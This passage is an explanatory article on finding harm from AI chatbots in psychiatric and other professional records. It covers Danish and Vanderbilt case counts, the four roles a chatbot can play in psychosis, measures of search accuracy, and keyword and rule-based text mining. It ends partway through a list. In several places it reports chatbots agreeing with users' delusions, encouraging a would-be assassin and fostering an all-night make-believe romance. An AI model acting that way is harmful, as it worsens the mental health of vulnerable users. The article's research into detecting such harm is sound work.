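# Using health, court, school and social work records to detect harm caused by AI

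## How a professional's record could reveal harm from AI

Clinicians, coroners, judges, teachers and social workers record what they learn about people at work. Since ChatGPT launched in November 2022, some of these records have described conversations with AI chatbots, and a few of those conversations seem to have done harm, for instance by strengthening a delusion. Researchers have begun to search these records for evidence that does not depend on the companies that make the chatbots. Most of the searches so far cover psychiatric notes. Aarhus University, in *New research*, reported 38 patients in one Danish region whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their illness. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* (2026) counted 28 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee with "AI psychosis", an informal label, not a diagnosis,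 for psychotic symptoms linked to chatbot use.

In an invented case, a man in hospital with schizophrenia tells a nurse that his neighbours are tracking him through his phone. He is certain of it because he asked ChatGPT and it agreed. The nurse writes two sentences about this in his notes, since a firmer delusion matters for his care. Eight months later, a researcher with permission to search the hospital's records searches for "ChatGPT" and finds the note. She decides that the chatbot probably made the delusion worse and adds the man to her count. She was able to find the case even though nobody had asked him about chatbots, the nurse didn't know of any study, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was not involved.

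Real cases are often less clear. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose clinicians saw the chatbot as one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause. They advise colleagues to ask patients which AI models they use, how often and for what.

### Passive and active surveillance

The nurse's entry is a professional record, meaning a note, report or ruling that a clinician, coroner, judge, teacher or social worker writes as part of their job. The part that names ChatGPT is a mention. A mention need not involve harm, so a note that a patient used the chatbot to draft a job application also contains one. Case-finding means searching records for people who meet a stated definition of harm. Stating the definition matters because readers would otherwise apply their own. Johnson and Bovbjerg give the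 same reason, in the epidemiology textbook chapter *Surveillance*, for the written criteria that US health officials use to confirm or rule out a reported disease.

Passive surveillance means watching for harm in records that already exist, without asking anyone to report it. Active surveillance means asking everyone in a defined group about harm, in a standard way. On the invented ward, a nurse would ask every patient the same question about chatbots at admission.

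Other fields distinguish active from passive surveillance differently. Johnson and Bovbjerg describe a health department doing passive surveillance as waiting for doctors and laboratories to send in reports. The FDA, the US drug regulator, also treats unsolicited reports from doctors and patients as passive in its drug-safety guidance, but it classes a review of medical records at selected hospitals as active if the aim is a complete count. A drug-safety specialist might therefore call some record searches active. Active methods generally give fuller data but need more staff, while Johnson and Bovbjerg call under-reporting inherent in all passive systems.

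### From harm to count

A harm reaches the researcher's tally only at the end of a chain of events:

1. A person uses an AI system.
2. The use harms that person.
3. The person meets a professional.
4. The person tells the professional about the AI.
5. The professional writes it down.
6. A search finds the note.
7. A reader judges that the note describes harm.

Any of these steps can fail. The man in the example might never have gone to hospital, or might not have mentioned the chatbot. The nurse might have written only that his paranoia was worse. If she had written "an app on his phone", a search for "ChatGPT" would have missed the note.

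Epidemiologists use the same structure for food poisoning. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) helps run FoodNet, a network that tracks foodborne infections, and CDC's *About FoodNet* describes a "burden of illness pyramid". At its base are people exposed to a germ. Some of them fall ill, some of those see a doctor, some of those give a specimen, and so on up to the few whose confirmed infection a laboratory reports. For this reason, the FoodNet Working Group (1997), in *Foodborne Diseases Active Surveillance Network (FoodNet)*, called passive data "only the tip of the iceberg". In Aarhus University's statement, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who leads the Danish research, used the same image for the chatbot cases.

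Because the steps multiply, moderate losses at each one add up to a large loss overall. Suppose, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic, that chatbots harm 1,000 people. If 30% of them meet a professional, 300 remain. If half of those mention the chatbot, 150 remain, and if the professional writes it down half the time, 75. A search that finds 80% of the notes returns 60. Assume that the reader recognises every one of them. Then

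0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.06,

and 6 of every 100 harms reach the count.

Getting patients to talk about their chatbot use would raise the tally more than improving the search. A perfect search would raise it only from 60 to 75, because software cannot recover what nobody said or wrote. If every patient talked about their chatbot use, the tally would rise to 120, and asking about it routinely might get nearly all of them to do so.

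Anyone who knew the shares could also work backwards from 60 counted cases to 60 ÷ 0.06 = 1,000 harms. FoodNet estimates the true number of illnesses in roughly this way, using surveys of laboratories, doctors and the public to measure each step. But an error in any one share makes the estimate wrong by the same factor. If only a quarter of patients mention the chatbot, rather than half, the same 60 cases imply 2,000 harms.

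A rising count is ambiguous for the same reason. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that raw counts of AI incidents depend on at least three things: how readily people observe and report incidents, how widely people use the systems, and how often a given amount of use does harm. If nurses who once wrote down a quarter of the chatbot stories they heard now write down half, the count doubles even if the harm stays the same. Østergaard thinks greater awareness among staff probably explains part of the increase in the Danish notes. The FDA's guidance likewise lists media attention and the time since a drug's launch among the things that affect reporting rates.

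Ascertainment bias is error that arises because some cases are more likely than others to be noticed and recorded. Catalog of Bias' *Ascertainment bias* gives an example from bicycle helmet research. Cyclists with minor facial injuries may appear in hospital data only because they came in with a head injury, which skews the data on facial injuries. Records of harm from chatbots could be skewed in a similar way. Suppose chatbots worsen delusions in 1,000 people and eating disorders in another 1,000, and that 60% of the first group but only 10% of the second see a professional. With the other shares as before, the tally would show 120 cases of delusion and 20 of eating disorder, even though the two harms are equally common. Psychiatric notes, the main source so far, will over-represent the harms that bring people to a psychiatrist.

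### Measuring the accuracy of a search

Researchers use a few standard measures to describe how well the search performs. The table shows an invented search of 10,000 notes, 100 of which describe harm from AI.

| | Note describes harm | Note does not describe harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Search returns the note** | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| **Search leaves the note out** | 20 | 9,780 | 9,800 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

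Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of true cases that a search finds. A search that finds 80 of 100 true cases has a recall of 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the search leaves out. If the same search leaves out 9,780 of 9,900 non-cases, its specificity is 98.8%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of returned items that are true cases. This search returns 200 items, of which 80 are true cases, so its precision is 40%.

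Most of the returned notes are false alarms despite the specificity of 98.8%, because notes that don't describe harm outnumber those that do by 99 to 1. Precision is even lower when harm is rarer. If only 10 of the 10,000 notes described harm, a search with the same recall and specificity would return 8 of them along with about 121 others, and precision would fall to about 6%. A person therefore needs to check the notes returned by a keyword search for a rare harm.

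Precision is easy to measure because the team already reads the notes the search returns. Measuring recall also requires someone to read notes the search left out. In the table, 20 of those 9,800 notes are missed cases, so a random sample of 500 would contain about one. Recall also measures only one of the steps between a harm and the tally. In the earlier example, the search had a recall of 80%, but 94% of the harms never reached the tally.

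All these figures assume that somebody knows which notes truly describe harm. In practice a reader decides, and readers disagree. Kappa measures the agreement between two raters beyond what chance would give; 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. The same table can illustrate it if the rows now hold one rater's verdicts and the columns another's. The two agree on 80 + 9,780 notes, or 98.6%. But raters who flagged notes at random, one flagging 2% and the other 1%, would agree on 97.04% of them (0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9704), nearly always because both passed over a harmless note. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

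(0.986 − 0.9704) ÷ (1 − 0.9704) ≈ 0.53.

Raters who agree on almost every note can still have only a moderate kappa. A high kappa does not prove that they are right, since two people with the same training may make the same mistake.

### Earlier searches: COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine

Østergaard's group had tried the approach twice before studying chatbots, on notes from the same psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region. In *Psychiatric Symptoms Related to the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Rohde, Jefsen and colleagues (2020) searched 412,804 notes on 14,561 adult patients from February and March 2020 for six words, including "corona", "virus" and "pandemic". Two readers split the 11,072 matching notes between them, and both reread the 695 that had seemed doubtful. They found 1,357 notes, on 918 patients, that described psychiatric symptoms related to the pandemic.

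That is a precision of about 12%. Most of the other notes concerned logistics, such as an appointment moved to the telephone because of the risk of infection. The readers also had to distinguish symptoms from reasonable fear. They counted fear of infection as a symptom in a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder, but not in a patient with severe asthma. Anyone reading notes about chatbots similarly has to distinguish harmful use from ordinary use.

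The group ran the same kind of search on patients under 18. According to *The mental health impacts of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a review of such studies, the researchers found 113 relevant notes on 94 children and adolescents. Those with anxiety, stress-related or mood disorders tended to fear the virus, while those with autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder tended to react to the loss of their routines. Counting search words alone would not have revealed this difference.

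In *Deterioration of patients with mental disorders in Denmark coinciding with the invasion*, Østergaard, Rohde and Jefsen (2022) searched 567,647 notes for any word containing "ukrain". Only 502 matched. Two readers independently assessed a random 100 of these and judged that 62 described a worsening probably due to the war, most often anxiety. Precision was about five times as high as in the COVID-19 search. They had chosen a narrow search for its specificity and acknowledged that this reduced sensitivity, since it would miss notes that mentioned only "the war". The researchers therefore warned against reading the result as a total and relied on the timing, as matching notes rose sharply after Russia invaded on 24 February 2022.

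That argument from timing will be weaker for chatbots. The invasion began on a known day, and people across Denmark heard of it almost immediately. People started using chatbots gradually and mostly in private, so a slow rise in mentions could reflect more use, more harm or more attentive staff.

### Independence from AI companies

The main alternative to professional records is company usage data, which an AI company derives from its own users' conversations. For example, Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites OpenAI's report that a small percentage of its users each week may show signs of emergencies related to psychosis or mania. Unlike hospital records, such data can cover people who never see a doctor. But the company chooses what counts as a sign and what to publish, and outsiders cannot check the results against the conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM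 Chat Logs* (2026) calls the automated tools behind such estimates "imperfect" and asks companies to share anonymised data on harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers.

The wider worry is that the industry that might face regulation controls the data regulators would need and is also a major funder of the research, as *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) observes. For social media, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) notes that companies may have reason to suppress inconvenient findings or steer scientists towards safer topics. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that when AI health guidance causes harm, "no record exists outside the platform". The nurse's note is a counterexample, but the claim holds for the other 925 of the 1,000 people in the invented example,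 because no professional wrote anything about their chatbot use.

A study's independence depends on who writes the record, who holds it, who pays for the study and whose software reads the record. A study may be independent in some of these ways but not others.

The nurse wrote her note to help treat a patient and had nothing to gain from making a chatbot look safe or dangerous. This independence is the method's most valuable feature, but it is weaker when an AI tool drafts the notes.

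A hospital or public authority usually holds the record, so an AI company cannot withhold it, but other people can. Danish law restricts access to the notes in the Ukraine study to approved projects by the region's own employees, so outside critics cannot recheck the readers' judgements, just as they cannot recheck OpenAI's.

Industry can fund a study even when it does not supply the data. The Danish chatbot study had no external funding, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has no chatbot, paid for the COVID-19 search. Ties to AI companies are common enough elsewhere in the field to be worth checking. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), an analysis of 185 reports of harm, discloses that two of its authors had OpenAI funding for unrelated mental health research and states that the company had no role in the study. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI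 chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) has a closer tie, because Microsoft AI funded the part in which people rated the material and the author who carried out that part works for Microsoft. Disclosure lets readers take such ties into account.

Software is the easiest of the four to overlook. A keyword search can be run without an AI company's product. Enevoldsen, Danielsen and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring of COVID-19 pandemic-related psychopathology using machine learning*, trained their own model to find pandemic-related symptoms in the Danish records, and its results rose and fell with the pressure of the pandemic. If a hospital instead gave its notes to a commercial language model, it might be using a chatbot maker's product to count the harms caused by that same product. An update to the model could then change the count from one month to the next, even if the patients and the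 nurses' notes stayed the same.

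## Searches of psychiatric records in Denmark and Tennessee

Østergaard's group studied chatbots with nearly the same method it had used for the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* (*Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica*), Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched 10,712,856 notes on 53,974 patients of the Psychiatric Services of the Central Denmark Region. Clinicians had written the notes between September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT's launch, and June 2025. The researchers wanted to know whether the notes contained any reports of possible harm, not how common such harm is.

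### Denmark: 38 patients in 10.7 million notes

The team searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and misspellings of the two, 22 terms in all. Busy clinicians mistype an unfamiliar product name in many ways, and PsyPost's *New research links use of ChatGPT to worsened psychiatric symptoms* gives "chatboot", "ChatGBT" and "ChatJPT" as examples. ChatGPT suggested the misspellings, which made the search slightly less independent of OpenAI. This is harmless because anyone can read the list and see what is missing.

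The search returned 181 notes on 126 patients, or about one in every 59,000 notes searched. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen independently read them for signs that chatbot use had contributed to the patient's symptoms, and discussed any disagreements until they reached a consensus.

The researchers looked for notes compatible with chatbot use having harmed the patient's mental health, and found them for 38 patients. Some of these patients might have got worse without a chatbot, so the researchers wrote of "potentially" harmful consequences throughout. The most common problem was delusions that grew worse or more fixed (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). At least 16 patients had other problems, which included mania, according to Aarhus University.

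Fewer than a third of the Danish cases involved delusions, the symptom most people associate with AI psychosis. A search for AI psychosis alone would have missed most of the patients Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen counted.

Other patients used chatbots without apparent harm. For 32 patients the use seemed constructive, such as understanding their symptoms or feeling less lonely, and 20 used a chatbot for practical tasks. Comparing the 38 patients with apparent harm to the 32 with constructive use doesn't show that chatbots hurt psychiatric patients more often than they help them, because harm is more likely to be recorded. A nurse has much more reason to write down that ChatGPT agreed with a patient's paranoia than that it helped him with a letter to his landlord.

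The study had little evidence on each patient. Patients had about 198 notes each on average, but only 181 notes, spread among 126 people, named a chatbot, so at least 71 of those people had only one such note. It gave a clinician's summary of what the patient had said about a conversation. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen had to judge whether that summary suggested harm without seeing what the chatbot had written.

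### Tennessee: 28 patients with AI psychosis

According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the hospital's records after noticing more patients arriving with delusions about AI. The patients who prompted the search were probably included in its count, so the count is not an independent test of what the clinicians had noticed. The search could still give a rough idea of how many such patients there were, and provide other patients to compare them with.

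Zachary Bergson and colleagues released the study as a preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, in June 2026 and published it in *JAMA Psychiatry* on 7 October. They searched for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI" in the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt between 1 December 2022 and 15 April 2026. They then excluded records unrelated to AI and those where the primary diagnosis did not include psychosis. Лищук (2026), in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, a Russian account of the published paper, reports that this left 187 encounters (visits or admissions) out of more than 578,000. They belonged to 73 patients aged 17 to 81.

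Three raters read the notes and sorted the patients into three groups:

| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| **AI psychosis:** chatbot use made psychotic symptoms worse | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| **Neutral use:** for example, looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| **Delusions about AI** with no documented chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |

Somebody had to read the notes because patients can have delusions about AI without ever having used a chatbot. A man may believe that an AI is controlling his thoughts, just as people have long had delusions about radio and television. If Bergson's team had counted every psychotic patient whose delusions involved AI, they would have reported 56 cases instead of 28.

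Some of those 28 patients with no documented use may have talked to chatbots for hours without anyone asking them about it. The division between the two groups depends on what clinicians happened to write down. Failing to ask about chatbots might have led to a case of AI psychosis being counted as only a delusion about AI, but it could not have added a false case of AI psychosis.

#### First episodes

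Bergson's team also checked the records to see whether AI had already been mentioned when each patient first sought care for psychotic symptoms. It had for 17 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, a significantly higher share than in either comparison group (p = 0.006 against neutral use and p = 0.03 against delusions about AI). With only 28 patients, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 76%.

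The patients with AI psychosis were also younger. Their median age was 27.5, compared with 32 for all 73 patients, according to *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean commentary on the study. They were more often diagnosed with unspecified psychosis, as one would expect early in an illness. The three groups did not differ significantly in past psychiatric admissions, prescriptions or suicide attempts.

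Julia Sheffield, a Vanderbilt psychologist who worked on the study, offered Psychiatric News an explanation. She said that people at the start of a psychosis are confused and "hungry for answers", which a chatbot will supply at any hour.

That may be right, but it does not follow from the 61%, which is the share of AI psychosis cases in which the patient was in a first episode. The title of the Psychiatric News article is about how common AI psychosis is among first-episode patients, and calculating that requires knowing how many patients of each kind the hospital treated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Vanderbilt treated 2,000 people in a first episode and 8,000 with a longer history of psychosis. AI psychosis would then have affected 85 in 10,000 of the first-episode patients and 14 in 10,000 of the others, a sixfold difference. If Vanderbilt had instead treated 6,000 and 4,000, the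 rate would be about 28 in 10,000 in both groups.

The comparison groups help a little here, because the notes of their members also mentioned AI and the members were less often in a first episode. But clinicians may have learned more about the first-episode patients, which would be ascertainment bias. Lee points out that a patient who arrives with psychosis for the first time may get a longer interview, which gives chatbot use more chances to come up. A hospital could settle this by asking every patient with psychosis the same question about chatbots.

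#### From preprint to journal

The published version changes little. The search period ends on 15 April 2026 instead of 1 April, but the group sizes are the same, so either the extra two weeks brought no new cases or the authors corrected the date. The journal version gives the total number of patients, which is needed to calculate a rate and was missing from the preprint's abstract. It also reports that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024, where the preprint's abstract had "the majority". The published title drops a subtitle that included the phrase "evidence of the new clinical phenomenon".

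Psychiatric News lists two limitations: the study covers a single site, and nobody has clinically validated its rating system. Iris Sommer, a psychiatrist who was not involved in the work, was struck by how few cases there were and, according to Lee, urged caution with the term "AI psychosis".

### Four roles for the chatbot

Because the term "AI psychosis" doesn't specify what the chatbot did, the Vanderbilt raters assigned the chatbot one of four roles in each of the 28 patients' cases. They had chosen the roles before they read the notes. The roles come from *Beyond artificial intelligence psychosis*, a 2026 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Torous explained them in an interview, Harvard's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026).

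A chatbot is a catalyst if it triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness. Torous regards this as the truest form of AI psychosis and the hardest to prove.

As an amplifier, a chatbot makes existing symptoms worse. Torous gives the example of a patient who is managing a known mental illness well until a chatbot draws them into a make-believe romance. The patient then stays up all night with the chatbot and sees fewer people.

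A chatbot acts as a co-author when it helps build a harmful story over many exchanges and encourages the user to act on it. In 2021 a young man broke into Windsor Castle intending to kill the Queen, and court records later showed that a chatbot had encouraged his belief that he was an assassin.

The chatbot is an object when the delusion is about the chatbot itself, such as a belief that it is conscious or has supernatural powers. Torous imagines a person developing schizophrenia who comes to believe this. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the illness.

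The raters' verdicts were as follows:

| Role | Patients | Share of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | 18 | 64% |
| Object | 6 | 21% |
| Catalyst | 3 | 11% |
| Co-author | 0 | 0% |
| None of the four | 1 | 4% |

Sources disagree about the last two rows. Lee reports no cases in which the chatbot was a co-author and one patient outside the scheme, as does 刘 (2026) in *与AI互动或加重初发精神病患者症状*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*. Лищук counts the chatbot as a co-author in that patient's case. But Лищук's percentages contain errors (18 of 28 is 64.3%, not 63.4%, and 1 of 28 is 3.6%, not 4.6%), so the version in the table is more likely to be correct. In both versions, the chatbot was an amplifier six times as often as a catalyst.

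That ratio depends on what counts as an existing symptom. In the Harvard interview, Torous applies the amplifier role only to patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions. The Vanderbilt raters cannot have applied that rule strictly. Only 11 of their 28 patients were not in a first episode, so at least 7 of the 18 amplifier cases must have been first episodes. Those patients presumably had odd ideas before they discussed them with a chatbot, but no doctor had yet recorded a psychosis.

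These patients would fit neither role under Torous's wording, because an amplifier requires a documented history and a catalyst requires that the patient had no earlier symptoms. The classification then depends on when the symptoms began, which a clinician usually learns afterwards from a patient whose memory of those weeks may be poor. If the raters had been stricter about what counts as an earlier symptom, they would have classed some amplifier cases as catalysts. The count of three catalyst cases is therefore less reliable than the 28, even setting aside whether such a label can show cause.

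The lack of cases in the co-author role probably reflects the limits of clinical notes as a source. Torous had expected this role to be more common than the catalyst. To recognise it, a rater needs to know how a story grew from one exchange to the next, and clinicians leave out this kind of detail when they summarise weeks of conversation in two sentences. An amplifier is easier to spot, because a note such as "ChatGPT told him he was right" is enough.

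Torous also told Harvard that after reading the news he had expected a wave of patients with AI psychosis, but that it never came. Clinicians at Vanderbilt thought they were seeing a rise. Both impressions fit the Vanderbilt count, which was only about one case a month even after May 2024. That is enough for attentive ward staff to notice, but too few for most psychiatrists to see one.

### Why the two rates differ

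The Danish team counted harm from chatbots in 38 of 53,974 psychiatric patients in central Denmark, or 7.0 per 10,000. The Vanderbilt team counted it in 28 of 215,712 in Tennessee, or 1.3 per 10,000. Most of this more than fivefold difference comes from the way the two teams counted.

| | Central Denmark Region | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| **Period** | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
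| **Patients** | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| **Records searched** | 10,712,856 notes | More than 578,000 encounters |
| **Search terms** | "Chatbot", "ChatGPT" and misspellings | AI keywords, including "ChatGPT" and "AI" |
| **Harm counted** | Any harm to mental health | Worse psychotic symptoms, in patients with a psychosis diagnosis |
| **Patients counted** | 38 | 28 |
| **Per 10,000 patients** | 7.0 | 1.3 |
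| **Delusions or psychosis only, per 10,000** | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Most of the difference between the Danish and Vanderbilt rates comes from how each team defined a case. Someone whose eating disorder grew worse after a chatbot gave dieting advice could count in Denmark but not at Vanderbilt, where the team discarded records without a psychosis diagnosis. Counting only the 11 Danish patients with delusions lowers the Danish rate to 2.0 per 10,000, and the ratio of the Danish rate to Vanderbilt's falls from 5.4 to 1.6.

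The remaining difference in rates could easily be chance. A fifth of the patients in the two studies combined were in Denmark, so if the underlying rates were equal, about 8 of the 39 cases of delusions or psychosis should have come from there. Eleven did, and chance alone would produce 11 or more about one time in seven.

The patients also differed. Vanderbilt's total includes everyone who received mental health care there, and most of them could not have counted as cases because they had no psychosis. If, for illustration, one patient in 20 had a psychosis diagnosis, the same 28 cases would come from about 10,800 people, and the rate would be 26 per 10,000 instead of 1.3. The Danish total also includes people who had no delusions for a chatbot to strengthen. Without knowing how many patients in each place had a psychotic illness, nobody can tell which group was at greater risk.

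The Danish search covered about 198 notes per patient, while the Vanderbilt search covered fewer than three encounters per patient. The units differ, since one admission can generate dozens of notes, but a gap this wide suggests that many Vanderbilt patients came only once or twice. A patient whom nurses write about every day has far more chances to mention a chatbot than one who comes in to renew a prescription. This difference alone could make the Danish rate higher even if chatbots did the same harm in both places.

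The difference in search terms has the opposite effect. "ChatGPT" was the matching keyword for 15 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis. The other 13 were found through other words, such as "AI". A search for "ChatGPT" alone might have found as few as 15 patients, or 0.7 per 10,000. The Danish team also searched for "chatbot", but would have missed notes that mentioned only "AI". Their figure is therefore probably lower than a search with Vanderbilt's terms would have given.

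Vanderbilt searched a longer and later period than the Danish team but reported a lower rate, so the dates also cannot explain the gap. Most of the Vanderbilt cases date from after May 2024, and the Vanderbilt search covered about 23 months after that point, compared with only about 13 for the Danish search. If the Danish team had kept searching until April 2026, it would very likely have found more cases, so the difference in dates makes the gap somewhat harder to explain.

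The criteria for harm may also have differed in strictness. In Denmark, the notes had to be compatible with harm, whereas the Vanderbilt raters placed each patient in one of three groups, including one for neutral use. No one has given both teams the same notes to see whether they would count the same patients.

#### Why neither figure is an incidence rate

An incidence rate is the number of new cases divided by the time that people in a population spent at risk. Neither search provides either number.

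The numerator of an incidence rate should count people whose harm from a chatbot began during the period. The searches instead counted patients whose clinical notes a reader later interpreted as describing harm. A note gives the date of the conversation with the clinician, but the harm may have begun months earlier. The many patients whom nobody asked about chatbots stayed in the denominator as if they were known to be unharmed.

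The denominator for the rate of cases should be the total time patients spent in care. Neither study's patient total shows how long each person was in care, so a patient seen once in 2023 counts as much as one treated for the whole period. If all 53,974 Danish patients had been in care for the full 34 months, the 38 cases would amount to 2.5 per 10,000 patients a year. If they had been in care for an average of one year, the rate would be 7.0.

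Neither study established how many patients used chatbots, so the risk to users can't be calculated. Danish clinicians recorded chatbot use for 126 patients, or 0.23%, surely a small fraction of those who used one. Dividing the number harmed by the number of recorded users would give 30% in Denmark and 62% among the Vanderbilt patients with psychosis, where 28 of the 45 recorded users had AI psychosis. Both figures are far higher than the actual risk of using a chatbot, because clinicians are more likely to record use that worries them.

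The two figures are best read as the share of patients with a recorded and recognised case, which makes comparisons with other numbers unreliable, even where the numbers agree. Lee sets the Vanderbilt result beside OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That estimate matches the Danish rate of 7 per 10,000, but only by coincidence. OpenAI's figure covers all kinds of users in a single week, including people whose symptoms may have nothing to do with ChatGPT. The Danish figure covers only psychiatric patients, over nearly three years, and counts harms that include eating disorders.

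### A third search, in London

A registered project in London could supply some of the missing totals. The South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* describes project 25-093. The applicant is Hamilton Morrin, who also led the analysis of 185 reports of harm. His team plans to search anonymised versions of the trust's clinical records through a system called the Clinical Record Interactive Search.

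The Danish and Vanderbilt teams searched for harm, whereas Morrin's project will first measure how often the records mention chatbots such as ChatGPT and Character.AI, which groups of patients are most likely to use them, and what they use them for. The researchers will then read the notes of some patients with psychosis and look for signs of a link between chatbots and symptoms that started or got worse. The register entry describes this plan but gives no results.

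Starting with chatbot use will let readers calculate what share of patients with psychosis became cases, if the team reports how many it reviewed. The Vanderbilt figures do not allow this. A breakdown by age or diagnosis would also show which patients' chatbot use gets recorded. If the records mentioned chatbots mainly for young patients in a first episode, Vanderbilt's 61% would seem more likely to reflect which patients clinicians ask about chatbots. If the records mentioned chatbots just as often for older patients with a long history of psychosis, but harm was still found mainly in first-episode patients, that would support Sheffield's explanation.

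The London search will still depend on what clinicians wrote. It can show how often they record chatbot use, but not how many of their patients use chatbots. If a group rarely appears in the results, that may be because staff do not think to ask them about it.

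## How software finds mentions of AI in clinical notes, and how accurately

Morrin's team will search records that researchers have been mining with software since about 2009. The *CRIS NLP Applications Library*, a catalogue from NIHR Maudsley BRC, the research centre attached to the London trust, lists more than 80 natural language processing (NLP) tools. They extract facts such as symptoms, drug use and living arrangements from the trust's written notes, but none covers chatbots.

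A tool for detecting harm caused by chatbots would have to find the clinical notes that mention an AI system and then judge which of them describe harm. Software is good at the first step but much less reliable at the second, partly because human readers also disagree about which notes describe harm.

### Keyword lists

The simplest method is to search the notes for a list of words, as the Danish team did with 22 terms. This needs no training examples, and anyone can repeat it. But it returns every note that contains one of the words, whatever the sentence means. The invented notes below would all match a search for "ChatGPT" or "AI", but none should be counted as a case.

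| Text in the note | Why it is a false alarm | A rule that might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| "Denies using ChatGPT" | The patient did not use it | Drop mentions just after "denies" or "no" |
| "Mother asked ChatGPT about his tablets" | A relative used it | Drop mentions whose subject is a relative |
| "AI scribe drafted this note" | The clinician used it | Delete this standard sentence before searching |
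| Monday's entry about ChatGPT, pasted into Tuesday's note | It repeats an event already on record | Delete text that repeats an earlier note |
| "On an AI since her breast surgery" | "AI" means aromatase inhibitor, a cancer drug | Drop "AI" near the names of such drugs |

AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and draft the note, could become a large source of false alarms. Cumming School of Medicine's *Suggested Patient Consent Script and Documentation Statement* offers clinicians standard wording for noting in the record that they used one. If a hospital adopted such wording, a search of its notes for "AI" would find more matches as more doctors used scribes, even if no patient had used a chatbot.

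Some product names work better than others as search terms. "ChatGPT" has no other meaning, but "Claude" is also a first name and "Gemini" is also a star sign. The London catalogue describes the same problem with "apath", the search term for apathy, which also appears inside people's names.

A keyword search can also fail because clinicians use the keyword in nearly every patient's notes. *Identifying Psychosis Episodes in Psychiatric Admission Notes* (Hua, Blackley and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on the notes of 1,196 patients with psychosis and 3,433 without, all admitted to McLean Hospital in Massachusetts. A search for words such as "delusion" and "hallucination" found every case, but only 26% of the patients it flagged had psychosis. That was the same percentage as in the whole sample, so the search did no better than returning every note. Presumably, admitting psychiatrists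 routinely mention hallucinations even when a patient has none.

Searches for "ChatGPT" do not have this problem yet, because few clinicians ask about it. If hospitals started asking every patient about chatbots, many notes would contain entries like "denies chatbot use". A plain keyword search would then be nearly useless, and researchers would need a method that recognises denials.

### Rules

Rule-based systems search for words on a list and check the surrounding text against set conditions. A widely used one, NegEx, checks whether a phrase such as "denies" or "no evidence of" appears near the search term. A related program, ConText, also checks whether the sentence is about the past and whether it is about the patient or someone else. Most studies in the field still use rules. *Natural Language Processing Applied to Psychiatric Clinical Notes* (2026) reviewed 101 studies published from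 2021 to 2025, of which 36 used rules alone and 34 combined rules with machine learning. Only six used large language models.

Rules work when clinicians use predictable phrasing, such as "Denies using ChatGPT". But in "ChatGPT told him he was not ill", the word "not" negates the illness rather than the use of ChatGPT, and a crude rule might discard the kind of note the researcher wants. "His brother showed him ChatGPT and he has barely slept since" mentions a relative but describes the patient's own use. A programmer can write an exception for each of these cases once someone has noticed it.

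Small error rates also add up over a patient's whole record. If a patient has 200 notes, the software has 200 chances to make a mistake, and one false alarm can be enough to count that patient as a case. The London catalogue's rule-based tool for cognitive impairment, for example, has to ignore phrases like "attention seeking" and "draw your attention to". Its precision was 96% when testers checked single mentions, but 78% when they checked whole patients with schizophrenia. The Danish and Vanderbilt studies both counted patients, so precision per patient would be the relevant measure for them.

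### Online activity in adolescents' notes

The closest tested precedent for searching notes for mentions of chatbots is a rule-based system from the same London trust. *Investigating online activity in UK adolescent mental health patients* (Sedgwick, Bittar and colleagues, 2023) describes software that found mentions of the internet, social media and online gaming in the notes of patients aged 11 to 17. The notes predate ChatGPT, but the task was similar because clinicians were writing about a new technology in their own words, with no standard form.

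The team first compiled a list of terms from published research, policy documents and their own clinical experience, and discussed it with young patients. The list covered devices ("computer", "iPad"), websites ("YouTube"), games ("Fortnite") and social media ("Facebook", "Instagram", "forum"). After trial searches of 5,480 notes on 200 patients, the team added misspellings and abbreviations such as "FB". The searches also returned many irrelevant matches, including disclaimers at the foot of emails and the trust's own web address in letterheads. The team dropped "email" because it produced so many false matches.

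The finished software processes each note in four stages:

1. It deletes unwanted sections of the document.
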